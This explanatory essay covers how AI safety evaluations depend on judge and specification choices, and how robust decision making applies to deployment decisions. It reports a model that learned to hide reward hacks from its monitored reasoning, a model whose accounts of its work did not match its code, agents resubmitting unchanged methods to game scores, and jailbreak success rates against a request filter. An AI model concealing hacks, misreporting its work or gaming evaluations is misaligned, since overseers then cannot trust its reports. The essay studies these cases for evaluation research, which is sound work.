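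Their baseline audit put GPT-5.5 through 120 conversations of up to six turns, with Grok 4.3 playing the user and GPT-5.5 itself as the judge. By the audit's definition, 82% of the conversations were free of deception. Repeating the conversations with the same settings gave rates from 82% to 87%, and Fogliato and colleagues treated differences smaller than that as noise. Having GPT-5.5 play the user raised the rate above 90%. The audited model may have behaved better, or this user may just have given it fewer chances to deceive. The rate also varied with the kind of pressure in the conversation, from 77% when the user stated something false to 87% when the user asked for an official answer. It ranged from 80% to 95% depending on the judge.

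Changing the judge also changed the rankings. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 18 points when GPT-5.5 was the judge and lost by 17 when Opus 4.7 was the judge. Fogliato and colleagues advise against basing a release decision on a gap between systems that is smaller than the shift that reasonable alternative specifications produce. The same advice applies to comparing one model before and after an intervention, provided the evaluator measures how much the difference between the two rates shifts, not just how much each rate does.

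The number of scoring rules can change the result. In ASSERT, a conversation fails if it breaks any applicable rule. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each of ten rules, and the errors are independent, a system that never deceives anyone will fail about 18% of its conversations. Splitting one broad rule into several narrow ones can therefore make a system look worse even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

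### Metrics that an intervention can change directly

Some metrics improve because the intervention acts on the measurement itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who monitored only that text would have seen a large improvement.

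The solutions showed the opposite trend. Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training, according to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from about 89 to 80.

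This run was small and was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. This supports the view that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

Both metrics here were supposed to indicate the same behaviour, whereas the critic's metrics traded off against each other. The penalty had stopped one of them from tracking that behaviour. Whenever an intervention can change a metric without changing the behaviour, evaluators need a second metric that the intervention can't change in the same way. If the invented lab had trained its chatbot to avoid being flagged by its first judge, the 20-point reduction measured by that judge would be weak evidence, and the lab should rely on human labels or a judge that wasn't used in the training.

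Training can also affect a model's own account of its work. peralice at first suspected that the graders had wrongly accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, because the model's descriptions of its solutions were reassuring, but the numbers in the code differed from the ones it had described. It can be difficult to find a metric that training doesn't affect. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising a model for admitting in its final output that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning.

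## Robust decision making and its criteria

Human labels and better metrics can settle some disagreements between analyses, but a company may have to decide whether to use a new training method before that happens. Robust decision making (RDM) is a way of choosing an action while such disagreements remain. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it around 2000 at RAND, an American research organisation, and analysts have used it mostly for long-term problems such as climate policy and water supply.

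### Deep uncertainty

A decision involves risk when anyone can work out the odds, as in roulette, and deep uncertainty when nobody can or when people can't agree on them. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, what outside conditions will affect it, or how much the various outcomes matter. They can list plausible possibilities but can't rank them by likelihood.

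The lab's decision about its retrained chatbot fits this definition. Its judges disagree about how much the training changed the model. Its staff may disagree about how many unnecessary refusals they would accept to prevent one harmful answer. Nobody knows what attackers will try after the release.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a scale of uncertainty. The top level is uncertainty that statistics can capture. Lower levels cover cases in which people can list the outcomes but not their probabilities, and the bottom level covers cases in which people don't know what they are missing. The margin of error from testing only 200 prompts belongs at the top, and the choice between two equally well-checked judges belongs lower down. Lempert and colleagues accept that analysts should look for the best action on average when they know the probabilities well, and recommend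 RDM for the other cases.

### How robust decision making works

Robust decision making (RDM) aims for better decisions rather than better predictions, as Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. RDM analysts start with the possible actions and look for the conditions in which each would fail, whereas a conventional analysis starts with an agreed forecast and finds the best action for it. People who disagree about the forecast may therefore still agree on what to do. RDM analysts use computer models without trying to find the one true model. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) describes this kind of modelling as assuming that many models are plausible and mapping how the conclusions change from one to another.

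Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the steps with a 2000 study in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise low-carbon technology.

The analysts set out the goals, the uncertain factors and the relationships between actions and results. Their main measure of success was economic output, after allowing for damage from climate change. They proposed four actions: a tax, a subsidy, both or neither. They then built a simulation in which producers choose between energy technologies and learn from one another's experience. The simulation had 30 uncertain inputs, including the future cost of each technology and the damage from climate change.

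Next, they tested the actions in many futures. In RDM, a future is one complete set of values for the uncertain inputs. A search program chose 1,611 varied futures, all of which reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Projected mid-21st-century emissions still differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures, so a model's fit to the past was a poor reason to trust its forecast.

The analysts then looked for the conditions in which each action did badly, a step now called scenario discovery. It normally uses algorithms that search the results for a short description of the failures. For the lab, this might be "attackers retry each request many times, and the output filter misses harmful advice presented as fiction". Those algorithms didn't exist in 2000, so Robalino and Lempert used a sampling method to find the five inputs most closely linked to emissions. The tax alone did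 best if climate damage was small or new technologies spread easily, and the combination did best otherwise. Even when the combination was the wrong choice, it was usually only a little worse than the tax alone, which could do much worse than the combination in other conditions.

Analysts use what they learn to revise the actions, then test the new versions. A revised action often pairs a signpost, a measurement that shows when to change course, with a response chosen in advance. Robalino and Lempert's subsidy, for example, would end once the technology had either gained a set share of the market or failed to reach a minimum share in time. As a final check, they used a program to search the other inputs for futures that would overturn their conclusion and found no plausible ones.

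It is hard to establish whether RDM leads to better results in practice. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it is too early to see the results of its long-term policies, and that existing evaluations cover how people use and perceive the tools.

### Five criteria and one table

After evaluating each action in each future, decision makers still have to choose an action. Suppose the lab can deploy the retrained model to everyone, deploy it to a limited group of users, or keep the old method. The training may work, have no effect or backfire, for instance by teaching the model to hide harmful advice from the filter. The payoffs below are invented and combine all the benefits and drawbacks relative to keeping the old method.

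| Action | Works | No effect | Backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 100 | −10 | −60 |
| Limited deployment | 45 | −5 | −25 |
| Keep the old method | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One action weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that choices should respect dominance, and the hard part is choosing among the undominated actions. None of the lab's three actions is dominated, so it needs another criterion to choose among them.

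The maximin rule is to choose the action whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are −60 for full deployment, −25 for limited deployment and 0 for the old method, so the lab would keep the old method.

Under minimax regret, the decision maker chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state. If the training works, the best payoff is 100, so the regret is 0 for full deployment, 55 for limited deployment and 100 for the old method. In the other two states the old method is best, and the regrets are 10 and 60 for full deployment and 5 and 25 for limited deployment. The maximum regret is therefore 60 for full deployment, 55 for limited deployment and 100 for the old method, so the decision maker chooses limited deployment.

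Maximin and minimax regret, which people sometimes confuse, lead to the same choice only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best available payoff is the same in every state, because regret is then a constant minus the payoff. In the lab's table, the best payoff is 100 in one state and 0 in the others. The old method forgoes that 100, which counts against it under minimax regret but not under maximin.

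The Hurwicz rule scores an action by its best and worst payoffs:

α × best payoff + (1 − α) × worst payoff

The decision maker chooses α, which runs from 0 for complete pessimism to 1 for complete optimism. At 0.5 the scores are 20 for full deployment, 10 for limited deployment and 0 for the old method. The old method scores highest when α is below about 0.36, limited deployment when it is between about 0.36 and 0.39, and full deployment when it is higher.

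Expected value with equal weights, also called the Laplace criterion, treats the states as equally likely and averages the payoffs. The averages are 10, 5 and 0, so full deployment ranks first.

The domain criterion, in its usual form, is the share of states in which an action meets a threshold. If the lab only wants to be no worse off than now, the old method passes in all three states and the other actions each pass in one. If it wants a payoff of at least 50, only full deployment passes in any state. The threshold can also be a limit on regret. If that limit is 55, limited deployment passes in all three states and the other actions each fail in one. The lab could justify any of the three actions by its choice of threshold, so it should set the threshold before seeing the payoffs.

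The choice also depends on which actions are listed, especially under minimax regret. Suppose someone adds a reckless option, such as deploying the new model to everyone and removing the other safeguards to save money, with payoffs of 130, −100 and −200. Its largest regret is 200, so minimax regret rules it out. But the best payoff if the training works is now 130, which raises limited deployment's largest regret to 85, while full deployment's stays at 60. The minimax-regret choice therefore changes from limited to full deployment, even though nobody should choose the added option.

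Adding a better option can help more than choosing a better criterion. Suppose the lab deploys to a few users first, then expands if the results are good and withdraws the model if they are bad. This staged plan has payoffs of 80, −3 and −8, which give it a largest regret of 20 and an average payoff of 23, so it wins under both minimax regret and equal weights. Maximin still favours the old method, but by only 8 points. If the lab's monitoring fails to detect that the training has backfired, however, the lab will expand anyway and could lose the full 60.

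### Why the criteria disagree

McPhail and colleagues break the calculation of robustness criteria into three steps. An analyst first transforms the outcomes or leaves them as they are, then selects the scenarios to use, and finally summarises the selected values in one number.

| Criterion | Outcomes | States used | Summary | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Unchanged | Worst | Single value | Old method |
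| Minimax regret | Regret | Worst | Single value | Limited deployment |
| Hurwicz rule | Unchanged | Best and worst | Weighted average | Depends on α |
| Equal weights | Unchanged | All | Average | Full deployment |
| Domain criterion | Pass or fail | All | Share that pass | Depends on the threshold |

Maximin and minimax regret differ only in whether the analyst converts payoffs to regrets, but that difference changes the lab's decision.

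McPhail and colleagues tested how often such differences matter in three water-management problems. For Adelaide, in Australia, they had 72 plans for expanding the water supply and 125 scenarios. For Lake Como, in Italy, they had 19 policies for releasing water and 28 scenarios. For the Waas, a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine delta, they had 11 flood-protection plans and 3,000 scenarios. Adelaide had one objective and the other two cases had two each, which gave five sets of results. The researchers compared ten metrics, not including the domain criterion, by checking whether two metrics put each pair of plans in the same order.

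Equal weights and minimax regret agreed on 89% to 100% of the pairs. Equal weights and maximin agreed on 90% to 100% for Como and the Waas but only 41% for Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario, meaning that supply didn't meet demand in any year, and maximin ranked them all as equal. Safety testers could run into the same problem. If a strong enough attacker can break every model, a worst-case comparison over attackers won't show which model is safer.

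Agreement was lowest for measures of the shape of the results. One of these, peakedness, agreed with equal weights on only 9% to 47% of the pairs. McPhail and colleagues conclude that the summary step affects rankings most, but that conclusion depends heavily on these shape measures, which don't directly show whether a plan performs well. In Adelaide, maximin disagreed with the other traditional criteria because of the scenario it used.

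The rankings from the lab's three criteria differ far more than those from the traditional criteria usually did in these cases. Maximin and equal weights rank the lab's three actions in exactly opposite orders, because the best action if the training works is the worst if it backfires. When one action beats another in every scenario, all the criteria rank it higher.

McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the metric to the decision. A pass-or-fail metric suits a hard requirement, such as a city not running out of water. Regret suits decisions where people also worry about paying for protection they turn out not to need. More severe failures justify more attention to bad scenarios. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five metrics on European energy policy and recommends using several and reporting average performance separately from its spread. If the metrics disagreed, the lab would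 at least learn that the decision depends on its own attitude to risk, which more testing can't settle.

### Applications to AI policy

Writers on AI policy have recommended this kind of analysis more often than they have done it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes regulating AI as a problem of deep uncertainty and calls for early action that regulators can scale up and adjust. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that no major governance framework includes systematic simulation of how companies would respond to the rules. The European Union based its AI Act on consultation, impact assessment and legal analysis.

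Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends RDM by name. The leading labs already have something like signposts, because their policies require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain capability level. Mengesha objects that these triggers are internal to each company and do little to coordinate a response if prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a public scenario registry where labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses. The registry would supply material for an RDM analysis, but Mengesha doesn't test any policies against simulated futures. Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, proposes software that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios for policy organisations, and reports having seen no such modelling in the field.

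*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) comes closer with a quantitative model of how a developer should divide its computing power among research, safety work and customers. The developer must choose a fixed rule before it knows which of 13 possible safety technologies it will get. The technologies differ in, among other things, how productive safety work is, how well its results transfer to stronger models and how much it speeds up dangerous capabilities. A rule's regret is the extra probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, compared with the best rule for a developer that knew the technology in advance. The chosen rule has the smallest worst-case regret among those that meet a budget and a 12-month deadline under all 13 technologies.

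This is minimax regret with two hard requirements. The analyst doesn't have to specify how likely each technology is, but does have to specify the probability of catastrophe under each one. In an RDM analysis, the analyst would then identify the conditions under which the chosen rule fails, and might replace it with a rule that changes as the developer learns which technology it has.

### Specifications in place of futures

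An evaluator can adapt the method by treating specifications as futures and identifying which action has acceptable results under all of them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* applies the same criteria to a similar problem, in which the available data can't determine which of several theories is true.

The analogy is imperfect because futures are events that may occur, while specifications are competing interpretations of the same world. The retrained model's true rate of harmful answers is unknown but already fixed. The lab can learn which future occurs by waiting, but it can't learn which judge was right that way. If it monitors the deployed model with the same judge, it will keep getting that judge's answer. A useful signpost has to come from another source, such as human labels or reports of actual harm.

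The lab can often get such evidence before it decides, and regret helps show how much the evidence is worth. If the lab would otherwise choose limited deployment, learning the true state first would improve its result by 55 if the training works, 5 if it has no effect and 25 if it backfires. Knowing the state is therefore never worth more than 55 to the lab. If it considers the states equally likely, full deployment gives an average of 10 and always knowing the state would give about 33, so a perfect answer is worth about 23. Human labels are imperfect, so they are worth less than that.

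Mistakes about specifications are also less likely to average out than chance variation is. A company that releases ten models may be lucky with some and unlucky with others. But if it evaluates all ten with a judge that wrongly scores cautious language as safe, it may make the same mistake ten times. A good average across specifications is therefore less reassuring than a good average across events that vary independently.

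The lab should first list the possible states, including ones its tests might miss, and then treat the specifications as evidence about those states rather than making each specification a column of the payoff table. Payoffs depend on what the model does, not on the number a judge reports. The lab's two judges could report 20 and 10 points in the same state because their error rates differ. A more dangerous problem arises if every judge misses harmful advice presented as fiction, because the training may then have backfired without any specification showing it. Listing states first still covers only the possibilities someone has thought of. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that decision theory deals with "known unknowns".

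The states must also cover what might happen in the future. With two rival readings of the test and three possible ways for attackers to respond, the lab would have six states to consider. Evidence about the model can't settle disagreements about which outcomes matter, so these need separate treatment. The lab can fill in the table once for each set of values and see whether the choice changes.

### Whether the scenarios hide probabilities

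RDM is meant for situations in which nobody can defend a set of probabilities, but the choice of scenarios may introduce probabilities implicitly. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the objection that an analyst who prefers an action because it succeeds in more scenarios seems to be treating the scenarios as equally likely. They cite a 1972 paper on robustness by Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who acknowledged that their measure was equivalent to using equal weights and counting every success as 1 and every failure as 0.

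Suppose someone splits "backfires" in the lab's table into two states with the same payoffs, one for each way the training could go wrong. The average for full deployment falls from 10 to −7.5 and the average for limited deployment from 5 to −2.5, so equal weights now favour the old method, even though nobody has learned anything about the training. Duplicating a state doesn't change the choice under maximin or minimax regret, but leaving one out can. Without "backfires", the largest regret from full deployment is 10, and minimax regret favours full deployment over limited deployment.

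One reply is to count probability assignments instead of states, as Martin Starr did in the original version of the domain criterion. The analyst considers every way of dividing 100% between the states and finds the share of these assignments under which each action has the highest expected value. For the lab's table, the shares are about 56% for full deployment, 42% for the old method and 2% for limited deployment.

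Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible defense of this count. A probability distribution covers possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the evidence is too weak to make any single probability assignment correct, the assignments aren't such possibilities, and measuring their share doesn't give them probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this defense is, partly because supporters of RDM often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct set exists. The defense is even weaker for states of the world, since exactly one of them is true. Specifications that estimate the same quantity are in a similar position, because that quantity has one true value, so the defense doesn't justify counting them.

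Starr's version can also split support between similar actions. If the lab listed two nearly identical forms of full deployment, they could split its 56% into 28% each, and the old method would win with 42%. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to vote splitting in elections. They suggest counting the assignments under which an action is good enough, as in approval voting, where people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. The same assignment could then count toward both forms of full deployment.

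The better defence of RDM is probably that its users can bring in probabilities openly at the end. Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, explains that analysts initially treat the scenarios as equally likely and judge their likelihood later, with the people affected by the decision. Suppose the lab's staff agree that there is a 20% chance of no effect but disagree about the other two states. Full deployment has the highest expected value until the chance of backfiring reaches about 48%, and the old method has the highest once that chance passes 50%. Someone who puts the chance of backfiring at 5% and someone who puts it at 30% can therefore agree on full deployment without resolving their disagreement, provided both go by expected value.

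Even when analysts state their weights openly, they must still choose which scenarios to use. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* examined water users in the Colorado River Basin with four sets of scenarios: one centred on recent history, one drawing on climate projections, one using reconstructions of the distant past, and one covering the full range of the others. Which factors mattered and which users were most robust depended on the set used. Reed concludes from this work that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems.

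In *Impact of scenario selection on robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) found that in a standard test case called the Lake Problem, the choice of scenarios greatly changed each option's robustness score but had relatively little effect on how the options ranked. This is less troubling than the Colorado result, but the two don't contradict each other, because the Colorado study ranked water users by vulnerability, while the Lake Problem study ranked the actions a decision maker could take. Each study also covers only one case. If the lab finds that limited deployment is acceptable in 85% of its scenarios, it should put little weight on the 85%. The finding that limited deployment did better than full deployment may be more dependable, and the lab can check it by repeating the analysis with scenarios chosen by someone else.

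## When to require an effect to hold in every analysis

The lab needs a rule for deciding whether to accept its own claim when its judges or specifications disagree. The strictest is the unanimity rule, under which an evaluator accepts an effect only if it appears in every specification or under every judge. Whether this rule is sensible or far too strict depends mainly on whether the analyses check separate requirements or measure the same thing repeatedly.

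### The intersection-union test

Statisticians call the formal version of the rule an intersection-union test. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed it for buyers who need a product to meet several standards at once. An upholstery fabric, for example, must be strong, keep its colour and resist fire. The buyer tests each property separately and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. The null hypothesis is that the fabric fails at least one standard.

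Suppose the lab claims that its training reduces harmful answers under both judges. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 11 to 29 points with the first judge and about 1 to 19 with the second. Both intervals are entirely above zero, so the lab can accept the claim. It couldn't accept a claim that the reduction is at least 5 points under both judges, because the second interval includes smaller reductions.

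Each test has at most a 2.5% chance of finding a reduction where there is none. Berger's proof shows why the lab can run two tests without making either stricter. If the joint claim is false, there is no reduction under at least one judge. The lab can accept the claim only if that judge's test wrongly finds a reduction, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. The argument works for any number of judges, even if their mistakes are correlated.

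If the lab accepted a claim whenever any one test succeeded, it would need a correction, because every extra test would add another chance of a false success. Ten independent tests with an error rate of 2.5% each have about a 22% chance of producing at least one false success, according to the US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022). The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each. In one of the guidance's examples, a migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, so no correction is necessary. In another, a burn treatment might count as effective if it either closes wounds faster or reduces scarring, so a correction is necessary.

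Requiring every test to succeed can be stricter than intended. If the training did nothing under either judge and the tests were independent, both would succeed only about once in 1,600 attempts (0.025 × 0.025). Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) point out in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"* that each test could then have an error rate of about 16% and the overall rate would still be 2.5%. The FDA doesn't accept looser separate tests, and Berger's worst case supports that position. A wrong acceptance is most likely when a product just misses one standard and easily meets the others. The decision then depends on a single test, so a 16% error rate would let through about one such product in six.

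That worst case can happen when the requirements are separate, since fabric can be strong and still burn easily. But if two accurate judges measure the same quantity, the reduction can't be zero for one and large for the other. Requiring unanimity is therefore much stricter for repeated measurements of one quantity than for a list of separate requirements.

### What the argument for unanimity assumes

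The case for rejecting a claim after a single failure rests on four premises:

- Every specification has the same estimand.
- Every specification is valid.
- A failure in any one of them would change the decision.
- The failures are not just noise.

An effect should have to hold in every specification when the claim covers every question the specifications answer, even if they have different estimands. The standards for fabric have different estimands, and failing one of them is enough to reject the fabric. Similarly, a lab that claims its training reduces harm both from attackers who try once and from those who try fifty times has to pass both tests. If the lab claims protection only against single tries, a failure against fifty tries doesn't refute the claim, because it answers a different question.

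When an effect must hold in every analysis, the validity of each analysis matters because one bad specification can make a sound result fail. Any of the crude keyword searches described earlier would probably have made a real 20-point reduction fail this test.

The premises also conflict when results disagree. If two judges estimate the same quantity, and one clearly finds a reduction while the other clearly finds none, at least one is biased. The lab then doesn't know which judge to trust, which may be a good reason to wait but doesn't show that its training failed.

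Whether an effect's failure to hold in one analysis would change the decision depends on the available actions. In the earlier example of a nearly free training method, the lab may be right to use the method even if the size of the effect is uncertain. Rejecting such a method because one interval included zero would be a mistake.

A test can also fail because it is too small. With 200 prompts, the lab might estimate a reduction of 3 points, plus or minus 9, which is compatible with no reduction and with a reduction of 12. An estimate of 0, plus or minus 1, would be much stronger evidence against the claim. The more tests a real effect has to pass, the more likely it is to fail one by chance. An evaluator should therefore treat a failed test as a counterexample only if its interval falls entirely below the smallest reduction worth having. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the lab needs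 more data.

### When agreement counts as evidence

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins suggested studying complex systems with several models that make different simplifications. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the details of any one simplification. The philosopher Schupbach quotes Levins's conclusion that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Specifications resemble these models because each usually makes a false assumption, such as that a judge makes no mistakes.

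Orzack and Sober (1993) objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is true. If all are false, they may agree because of a shared assumption.

The best defence of requiring unanimity is that the lab can trust a unanimous result if any one of its specifications is sound. If one of its judges is right and all of them show a reduction, the reduction is real, even if the lab doesn't know which judge is right. A majority vote gives no such guarantee, because the judge that is right may be in the minority. However, the lab needs to know that the specification that failed is sound before it treats a single failure as a refutation.

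The guarantee fails when every judge has the same flaw, such as missing harmful advice presented as fiction. *The epistemic value of independent lies* argues that models can't be statistically independent in the way needed for their agreement to count as separate confirmations. Specifications have the same problem because they often share prompts and outputs. The lab can still work out which flaws two methods could share. Agreement between a model judge and human raters rules out more of these flaws than agreement between two model judges with the same instructions.

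*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) opens with a passage in which Charles Peirce says reasoning should be like a cable rather than a chain. A chain breaks at its weakest link, but a cable can be strong even if each fibre is slender, as long as there are enough connected fibres. Requiring an effect to hold in every analysis treats the evidence as a chain. This is right when each analysis tests a separate requirement, but noisy measurements of one quantity are more like a cable, so one weak result shouldn't decide the conclusion.

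### Claims that one failure should defeat

#### Attackers who choose the weakest point

Requiring an effect to hold in every analysis suits claims about protection from attackers, because an attacker who finds one method that works will keep using it. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that admits or blocks requests before they reach a model. To decide, the filter consults a memory of earlier attacks, each stored with a similar but harmless request.

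On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, Choi and colleagues disguised 176 tasks with each of six jailbreak methods. They counted an attack as successful if the system didn't refuse the task. Without the filter, every method succeeded at least 96% of the time. The filter lowered the success rate of all six, to between 0.9% for a method that scrambles the text and 53.2% for one that uses persuasion. An attacker who picked a method at random would succeed about 30% of the time with the filter in place, but one who knew which method works best would succeed more than half the time.

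Choi and colleagues also report that their filter had the highest F1 score against every attack on both of their benchmarks. F1 combines the share of harmful requests blocked with the share of harmless ones admitted. The claim would fail an intersection-union test because of one attack on HarmBench, their other benchmark, where the filter scored 87.4 and its closest rival 86.5. Against that attack, the filter let through slightly more harmful prompts than the rival (20.5% against 19.1%), and the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap almost completely.

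To check whether the choice of judge mattered, Choi and colleagues sent all 14,584 stored judge calls to a second model from a different company, leaving the answers unchanged. On AgentHarm, the two judges agreed on more than 99.6% of the calls for every system, and no reported rate moved by more than 0.3 points. This is good evidence that the AgentHarm results didn't depend on the judge, but the judging was easy because it only involved recognising refusals, and it excluded the tasks that the filter had blocked. On HarmBench, the researchers scored the filters without a judge by comparing each decision with the benchmark's own label. Only the unprotected model's attack success rate needed a judge, and it rose by 10.4 points when the judge changed.

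The choice of attack mattered far more, and six known attacks can't represent everything an attacker might try. In another experiment by Choi and colleagues, the filter started with a small memory that held no examples of the persuasion attack, and 73.9% of those attacks on AgentHarm succeeded. After the filter learned from a stream of them, the rate fell to 34.5%. Choi and colleagues did not test attackers who know both the filter's instructions and the contents of its memory, or attacks in languages other than English.

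#### Training that improves only what the test measures

A training process can also find the weakest point without anyone intending it to. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each problem and built on the ones that scored well.

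In one experiment, a team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The agents were scored on a single benchmark, where their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Someone who had seen only the first benchmark would have reported a large safety gain.

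The main experiments used three to five benchmarks for each problem and combined them with a geometric mean:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Here c is the fraction of the gap that a method closes on one benchmark, and n is the number of benchmarks. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, its score is zero. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third scores about 0.20, although its ordinary average is about 0.60. This scoring rule builds a mild unanimity requirement into the search, so the agents can't succeed by neglecting the hardest benchmark.

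The search still gives each problem about 150 chances of a lucky score, much like accepting a claim when any test succeeds. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Benchmarks that the agents never saw give better evidence, and on these the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. The chosen methods also did better in almost all of the open-ended audits, in which another AI model invented new scenarios.

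These results support the claim that the agents reduced all ten problems as measured. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. Their method also can't address a problem that nobody can measure yet.

#### Irreversible actions and universal claims

Requiring every analysis to agree is also reasonable before an action that nobody can undo. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies if one neglected test result turns out to be correct. Before removing a safeguard, the developer should require every analysis to show that the removal is harmless. Requiring every analysis to show that a cheap safeguard helps before adding it could needlessly leave people unprotected.

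The wording of a claim can also require the effect to hold in every analysis. "This training reduces harmful answers under every attack" is false if there is one real exception. The lab would need less evidence if it claimed an average reduction or named the attacks it tested.

### Weaker rules for repeated measurements

When several judges score the same replies, their scores are usually closer to repeated measurements than to separate requirements. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used six judges in *SHALLOWDEFEND* to test a defence against attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write down the user's likely intent and a decision to comply or refuse before replying. One training version rewarded the model for the right decision, and the other rewarded it when a separate classifier judged the reply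 safe.

The claim that this training makes the models safer meets a demanding standard. Both versions had a higher share of safe replies than the original model in all 60 combinations of six judges, five benchmarks and two models, and the smallest gain was 2.6 points. The judges agreed only moderately on individual conversations, so their verdicts were not just duplicates. However, one of the six judges was also the classifier that supplied the reward for the second version, so only five were independent of that version's training.

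Ma and colleagues' claim to have the safest method is weaker. With one judge, a rival method did better than their first version on human-written attacks, 81.8% to 78.8%. That gap is small enough to be noise, but so are some of the gaps that favor their method.

All six judges also assessed the same kind of success. The training made the models refuse more harmless requests, and on one test the refusal rate rose from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen and from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama. The attacks were fixed scripts, so the results don't cover an attacker who adapts to the defence. Agreement among the judges can't make up for that, because they all scored replies to the same scripts.

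One rival method, X-Boundary, alters the model's internal representations to separate harmful from harmless content. The table shows how much each method changed Llama's share of safe replies on one benchmark, CoSafe. The ShallowDefend column is for the version that rewarded the right decision.

| Judge | X-Boundary | ShallowDefend |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | +8.7 points | +13.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | +11.9 points | +16.5 points |
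| StrongREJECT | +25.9 points | +31.2 points |
| HarmBench classifier | +11.3 points | +20.5 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | −3.9 points | +2.6 points |
| Qwen3Guard | −7.7 points | +9.0 points |

With 1,400 conversations, chance is unlikely to explain X-Boundary's gains and losses. Changing the judge doesn't move all methods' scores together here, contrary to what Ma and colleagues write. At least one judge must make different errors on the original model and on X-Boundary, and human labels could show which judge does.

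The reversal is even larger on another benchmark, AdvBench. X-Boundary beats the original Llama model by 43 points with gpt-5-mini and trails it by 28 with Qwen3Guard. But the original model's AdvBench scores are suspiciously high under all five additional judges, so that part of the data may contain an error.

If the lab had results like these, it could use one of several rules weaker than requiring a significant effect under every judge.

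Requiring an effect to hold in every analysis could mean that every estimate must have the same sign, however uncertain each one is. Under this rule, ShallowDefend passes on CoSafe and X-Boundary fails. The rule is easy to apply, but it treats a tiny improvement as equal to a large one. In Chen and colleagues' deception experiment, one method scored just above zero, so it had improved every benchmark at least slightly. But in the audits it did worse than no training, scoring 8.1 against 7.5 on a scale where higher is worse.

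The lab could instead require an effect under a minimum share of judges. X-Boundary would pass with a minimum of 60% and fail with a minimum of 80%. Closed testing, covered in *Multiple testing* (2026), can give a statistical guarantee for the number of judges that show a real effect. The evaluator tests every group of judges for evidence that at least one judge in the group shows a real effect. Suppose there are four judges, and the only groups without such evidence are the first judge alone, the second alone, and those two together. At most two judges can then show no effect, so the effect is real under at least two. But the lab could still raise or lower the share by adding judges that resemble one another.

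A third option is to require an overall benefit and set a limit on the worst result. With a limit of 5 points, X-Boundary would fail because of its 7.7-point loss under Qwen3Guard, but a 1-point loss under a single judge wouldn't be enough to reject the method. This is usually the best rule for repeated measurements because it accounts for how bad the worst result is.

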